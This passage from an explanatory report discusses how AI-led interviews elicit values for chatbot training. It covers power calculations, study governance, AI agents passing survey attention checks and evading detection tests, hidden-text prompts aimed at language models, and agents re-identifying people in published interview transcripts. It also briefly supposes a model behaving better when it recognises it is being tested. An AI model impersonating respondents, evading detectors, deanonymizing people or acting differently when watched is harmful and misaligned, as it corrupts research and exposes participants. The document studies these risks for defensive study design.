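| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

None of the differences was larger than chance could explain. Adaptive follow-ups did no better than fixed ones. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds, accuracy was 40.2% with adaptive questions and 39.4% with fixed ones.

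GPT-5 could have missed useful evidence, so Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. Claude had been given the right answers, which could have influenced its judgement, so the researchers also had it read the transcripts without the answers. It then found relevant material for about half of the 782 combinations of person and question, but an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the question for only nine. Where it found relevant material, the option that the transcript favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time.

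The interviews did reveal something about the participants. When GPT-5 made two guesses at a person's Myers-Briggs personality type, one was right 54% of the time with the follow-ups included, compared with 33% from the main questions alone. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not the policies people use to make decisions. For instance, someone may sincerely value both honesty and kindness without having said which should take priority when her mother is ill. A developer who knew only that most people value honesty wouldn't know how they want a chatbot to handle a conversation about that situation.

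With 46 participants, the study rules out an average improvement of more than about three percentage points, but not a smaller one. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and some people might have answered them differently on another day. The interviews also covered people's lives in general, whereas Moral Graph Elicitation focuses on one specific request to a chatbot and may predict opinions about that request better. Other research has been more encouraging. Su and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which models given two-hour interviews reproduced many of a person's survey answers. Chopra and Haaland's interviews about the stock market predicted later investment choices, but an interview about investing is much closer to the decision it predicts than a general interview is to an unfamiliar dilemma.

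Su and colleagues suggest asking people about real trade-offs they have made in situations like the ones a model will face. Their four fixed follow-ups partly did this by asking about a forced compromise and about breaking one's own rule. GPT-5 cited answers to the fixed follow-ups more often than answers to the adaptive ones, but its predictions didn't improve, so the questions may need to resemble the actual decision more closely.

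## Designing and checking a whole study

Suppose a developer pays a university to find out what American adults value in how a chatbot talks to someone about a relative's serious illness, so that it can train its own chatbot on the findings. The university can afford 20,000 interviews. It could have one model conduct them all, as Anthropic did with its 80,508 interviews, and publish the percentages. Or it could divide the participants into groups and compare their results to see how much the interviewer influenced the answers.

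### The study from start to finish

The university invites people from a random sample of home addresses. Those who agree answer a few questions about their age, education, politics and use of chatbots, and software then randomly assigns each person to a group. The study needs 24,800 people in all, including 4,800 who won't have a conversation.

A panel of people with different religions and politics reviews the six main questions, and a translation team prepares the Spanish version. If the panel can't agree on a neutral word, the software alternates between two words. Half the participants get the questions about honesty first, and the other half start with the questions about comfort.

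Four models from different developers interview 4,800 people each, or 19,200 in total. Half of each model's participants get follow-up questions from a fixed list, and the other half get follow-ups that the model writes and a second model checks. Four models, two question orders and two kinds of follow-up make 16 versions of the interview, with 1,200 people each. Every participant counts towards all three comparisons, so the university doesn't have to recruit separate people for each.

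Forty trained interviewers hold another 800 interviews, 20 each, in the same typed chat. Of the 4,800 people without a conversation, half answer the six questions alone in writing and half don't answer them. Everybody then fills in a values questionnaire. A random half of each group also answers different items from the questionnaire beforehand and writes a sentence about what matters most.

At the end of the interview, participants choose between several summaries of their view. Before they choose, 5% of those in the AI-led interviews (960 people) see a deliberately wrong summary. Analysts leave these people out of the main comparisons. Human coders sort 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to measure the classifier's errors. Four weeks later, everyone fills in the questionnaire again. Those who wrote a sentence before an interview see it next to the summary they approved, and say which one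 they stand by.

Much of the software already exists. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform that can ask the main questions word for word, assign people to different versions and share a study's exact configuration. It can also run open models on the researchers' own computers, which protects a study from unannounced model updates.

### How many people each comparison needs

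Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If two groups have *n* people each, chance alone makes their averages differ by about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The test requires a difference 1.96 times that size. To pass it 80% of the time, the real shift *d* must be larger by another 0.84 times that size, which gives

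*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), or *n* ≈ 15.7/*d*².

The last column below converts each shift into a percentage, assuming that people's views follow a bell curve and that half of them would otherwise have put honesty first.

| Shift (*d*) | People needed per group | Share who put honesty first after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 390 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 52% |

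For groups of different sizes, √(2/*n*) becomes √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). The study's comparisons could then reliably detect these shifts:

| Comparison | People | What a difference would reveal | Smallest reliable *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two question orders | 9,600 each | Answers that depend on what came first | 0.04 |
| Fixed or free follow-ups | 9,600 each | Follow-ups that favour some values | 0.04 |
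| One model or another | 4,800 each | The influence of a particular model | 0.06 |
| AI interview or no conversation | 19,200 and 4,800 | Influence that all four models share | 0.05 |
| AI interview or writing alone | 19,200 and 2,400 | An effect of the conversation beyond that of thinking | 0.06 |
| AI or human interviewer | 19,200 and 800 | An effect of being interviewed by a machine | 0.12 |
| AI interview or no conversation, four weeks later | 11,520 and 2,880, if 60% return | A shift that lasts | 0.06 |

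The figure for human interviewers accounts for differences between them. If 2% of the variation in answers comes from the interviewer, 800 interviews by 40 interviewers give about as much information as 580 independent ones.

The questionnaire that half the participants fill in beforehand makes the comparisons more precise, because analysts can adjust for differences that existed before the interview. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation *r*, the sample size needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.7, the study needs only 51% as many participants, so the half with earlier answers gives about as precise a result as the whole group would without them.

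### What 20,000 interviews buy

A developer making one decision about one chatbot probably doesn't need to detect a shift as small as 0.05. It would train the chatbot in almost the same way whether 50% or 52% of people put honesty first. The large sample is more useful for studying small groups. A religious community that makes up 2% of the population would have about 384 people in the AI interviews and 96 in the groups without a conversation, so the university could detect a shift of about 0.32 within that community. With a tenth of the sample, it could detect only shifts of about 1.0 or more, which are very large.

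If money is short, the university should reduce the number of interviews first and keep all the groups. With 2,000 interviews and every group a tenth of the size, the smallest detectable shifts in the table above would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The comparison with no conversation could still detect a shift of 0.14, and the comparison with human interviewers a shift of 0.37. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues found shifts of 0.37 to 0.51, so even this small study would probably detect an influence of that size, whereas a study of 20,000 interviews with one model and no other group could not.

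The next saving is to use two models instead of four. The human-led group is the most expensive per person, since 800 interviews of 15 minutes take 200 hours, not counting training. Without this group, the university couldn't tell whether people answer a machine differently from how they answer a person. The questionnaire group should be the last one cut, because it costs little and is the main protection against an influence that all the models share.

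Simulated participants can't replace any of these groups. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, found that AI-generated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

### Faults that the groups would share

Comparing groups can't reveal a fault they all share. If the panel didn't think to ask about the cost of care, the topic may hardly appear in any version. People may also present themselves as kinder than they are, whether they are answering a model, a human interviewer or a questionnaire. Pilot interviews with a very open first question would help with the missing topic, but the second problem has no comparably easy remedy.

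Many participants will also have used chatbots for years. If this has already changed their values, random assignment spreads that change evenly across the groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal it. Analysts can use the short questions at the start to compare heavy users with people who never use AI, but heavy users and non-users also differ in many other ways.

A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing it and behave better than usual. Even an accurate record may not predict what people would want in a situation they didn't discuss. The university can test this by giving participants new dilemmas at the follow-up and comparing their choices with predictions from their summaries.

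### When an AI answers the questions

Online studies pay people to take part, so some participants let an AI answer for them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that completed whole surveys from a general prompt of about 500 words. It gave each simulated person an age, income and education, remembered earlier answers, moved the mouse and made typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. One question included instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

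In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that it is much easier for an AI agent to complete a survey from a link than to stay on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour across studies. They also distinguish these agents from people who get a chatbot's help with an answer. Their distinction is useful, though one of them works for Prolific, a platform with an interest in the matter, and another used to advise it.

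Later measurements vary widely between platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on 211 people who answered in person and on several kinds of AI agent. They kept the five that best separated people from agents, including instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and tests of typing rhythm. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the share who failed any test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

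Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, funded by Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The two studies used different tests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that the choice of platform matters a lot.

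In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection. But it cost $6.23 to run, for a payment of $1, and took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for people. The cost and time protect a study from somebody who wants the payment, but much less from a group willing to spend money to influence how a chatbot behaves.

In interviews about values, people can also paste a chatbot's text into a long open answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons. But if a woman asks a chatbot to phrase her thoughts about her mother, the record may present the chatbot's priorities as hers, and tests for fully automatic agents may not catch it.

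Even a small amount of this could affect the comparisons. Suppose that AI writes the answers of 10% of people in the interview groups, because an interview takes more effort, but only 5% in the groups without a conversation. If AI answers are one standard deviation away from human ones on average, the groups will differ by

(0.10 − 0.05) × 1 = 0.05 standard deviations,

although no interviewer influenced anyone. That is the smallest shift the study set out to detect.

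Recruiting from addresses helps because an AI agent can't simply sign up. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that the threat is much greater when an AI can opt into a sample, and that it almost disappears in face-to-face interviews. The university should therefore ask a few hundred random participants to take the typed AI interview under supervision, perhaps in a public library. If their answers resemble those given at home, AI-written text probably isn't a large problem. For everybody else, the university can combine several tests. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data but that no single method worked reliably.

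### Participants who drop out

Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to their interviews about migration but could analyse only 571. The researchers asked participants to type in an identification number, but couldn't match interviews to questionnaires for about a quarter of them. Others gave up, mostly people who had to speak. Most people who could choose between speaking and typing chose to type. The example study therefore uses typed interviews and links the records automatically.

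In the German study, typed answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange, so the university should put its most important questions before that point in as many versions as it can.

Drop-out can produce a false shift even after perfect random assignment. Suppose that 25% of people abandon the interview and 10% abandon the questionnaire, and that those who leave would have scored 0.3 standard deviations lower than those who stay. The interview average is then too high by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 standard deviations, and the questionnaire average by 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03. The groups differ by 0.045 solely because of who left. Analysts can use the short questions asked before assignment to check how the leavers differ and correct for part of this. But even with 20,000 interviews, they could measure a shift of 0.05 precisely and still be unable to tell whether drop-out caused it, which is another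 reason to spend less on size and more on keeping people in the study.

### Identifying people from their transcripts

Outside auditors need transcripts to judge how a model interviewed people, but publishing transcripts can reveal who was interviewed, even with names removed. In December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of its 1,250 interviews with professionals. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned a published work. Language models with web search identified the work in six of those 24. Some of the works were theses with a single author, so identifying the thesis also identified the person interviewed. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

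The AI interviewer made some people easier to identify. Several scientists described their project only in general terms at first, but the AI's follow-up questions drew out details that identified it. Good interviewers ask for concrete detail, so better interviewing makes this problem worse. The scientists also said things they might not want colleagues to read, including criticism of collaborators and doubts about their own skills.

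Li asked Anthropic to take the data down, at least temporarily, and to ask participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been warned to leave out identifying information. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Participants who agreed to publication may not have understood that a stranger could find their name for 50 cents.

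Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including cases where the search narrowed the possibilities to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. At 3.4%, 680 people in a study of 20,000 would be identifiable. The share might be lower among the general public, who have usually published less than scientists, but they would be talking about faith, illness and family.

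Since nobody outside Anthropic could check the missed cases, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from the public details of real people. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. This rate overstates the risk for most participants, because everyone in this set had a public web page. The researchers also masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects had already been identified by models. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them.

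The university therefore shouldn't publish its transcripts online. It can publish the questions, instructions, model versions and totals, and let approved auditors read transcripts on a secure computer that doesn't allow copying. Participants could agree to have their own interviews published after seeing the edited versions, but those who agreed would be an unrepresentative sample, so auditors couldn't rely on those interviews alone.

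Auditors can read a random sample of transcripts instead of all of them. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of interviews, the chance of missing it in *n* random transcripts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* = 1% and *n* = 300. Reading 300 transcripts from each of the four models would therefore probably reveal any fault that affects one interview in a hundred. For a fault that affects one in a thousand, auditors would need about 3,000 transcripts per model, and a classifier would have to search them first.

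### Who controls the study

The developer in this example has an interest in the results, because it can avoid an expensive change if people want what its chatbot already does. So the university should run the interviews, a separate organisation should code them, and the developer should receive only the coded results and the summaries that participants released for training. None of the three should choose the auditor alone. The auditor should pick the transcripts itself, because an organisation could leave out its worst ones.

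Before the first interview, the university should deposit its questions, instructions, model versions and planned analyses with an independent archive, which should publish them only after the last interview. Otherwise, participants could read what the researchers expected, and people designing AI agents could read the detection tests. The one agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues escaped detection that way. The developer should also state in advance which results would lead it to change the chatbot, and later report what it changed.

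Participants need a way to correct or withdraw their answers. The university can give each person a code that opens their record without revealing their name and works for eight weeks after the interview. That leaves them a month after the follow-up to reconsider. Training should start only after this deadline, since removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. If someone corrects a summary, the university should keep the old version for the audit but send the developer only the new one.

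Anthropic's terms have changed between studies. For interviews in December 2025, Anthropic said it would store answers for up to five years. It also said that Claude might draw on a user's earlier conversations if they had switched on its memory, so Claude could have had much more information about some participants than others. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists, in line with choices participants make during the session. It may also combine responses with summaries of how people use Claude. Sharing could make outside checks easier, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

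### Professional rules and the law

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its ethics code in June 2026 to cover AI interviews. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to name the sponsor and the organisation that did the work, and to disclose what they used AI for and where people checked its output. They must publish the exact questions and any instructions to chatbots when they release results. Participants may withdraw or refuse any question. Before disclosing information about participants, researchers must consider what current AI tools could do, which addresses the problem Li found. Researchers should also make datasets available for independent checks, normally within a year and after removing identifying details.

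*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, May 2026), a report for AAPOR, rates AI data collection as high risk because nobody can practically review every conversation. It advises treating each configuration of a model as a separate interviewer and measuring how much its respondents' answers resemble one another. For studies that others should be able to reproduce, it recommends disclosing the model version, the prompts and whether the transcripts can be released. NORC's *A Framework-Driven Approach to Responsible AI in Survey Research* takes a similar general position, calling for established frameworks and human oversight.

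These rules mainly concern disclosure. A researcher who used one model, one question order and no comparison group could follow the AAPOR code by saying so and acknowledging the limitations. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow the code, but the code isn't law.

European law imposes further duties if the study includes people in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives special protection to information about political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs, which a values interview will almost certainly contain. Consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give, and people can have inaccurate data corrected, although there are exceptions for research. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but whether data counts as anonymous depends partly on the time and money needed to identify someone, which can be as little as four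 minutes and 50 cents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date from which providers must ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

### How existing studies compare

Researchers have already used most parts of the example study, but in separate and mostly small projects.

| Safeguard | Study that used it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of interview and fixed questions | Austin and colleagues, 2,243 people | No follow-up weeks later |
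| Random assignment to several models | Rahman and colleagues, 150 people | The models helped people think and didn't interview them |
| Group without a conversation | Rahman and colleagues, 50 people | They read an AI-written text |
| Human-led group | Guven and colleagues, 21 people | No measure of influence on values |
| Follow-up after weeks | Teng and colleagues, 53 people | The chatbot was meant to persuade |
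| Human check of the coding | Wuttke and colleagues, 571 people | Everyone had the interview before the questionnaire |

The two projects closest to the training of AI systems did less. Klingefjord and colleagues used one model and compared their interviews with statement voting only on participants' satisfaction. Anthropic's account of its 80,508 interviews describes a single interviewer and no comparison group. Anthropic's invitation reached more than three times as many people in a week as the example study needs, so a shortage of participants didn't prevent it from doing more. It could have randomized question order by adding just a second version of the script, and recruited a questionnaire group through the same pop-up.
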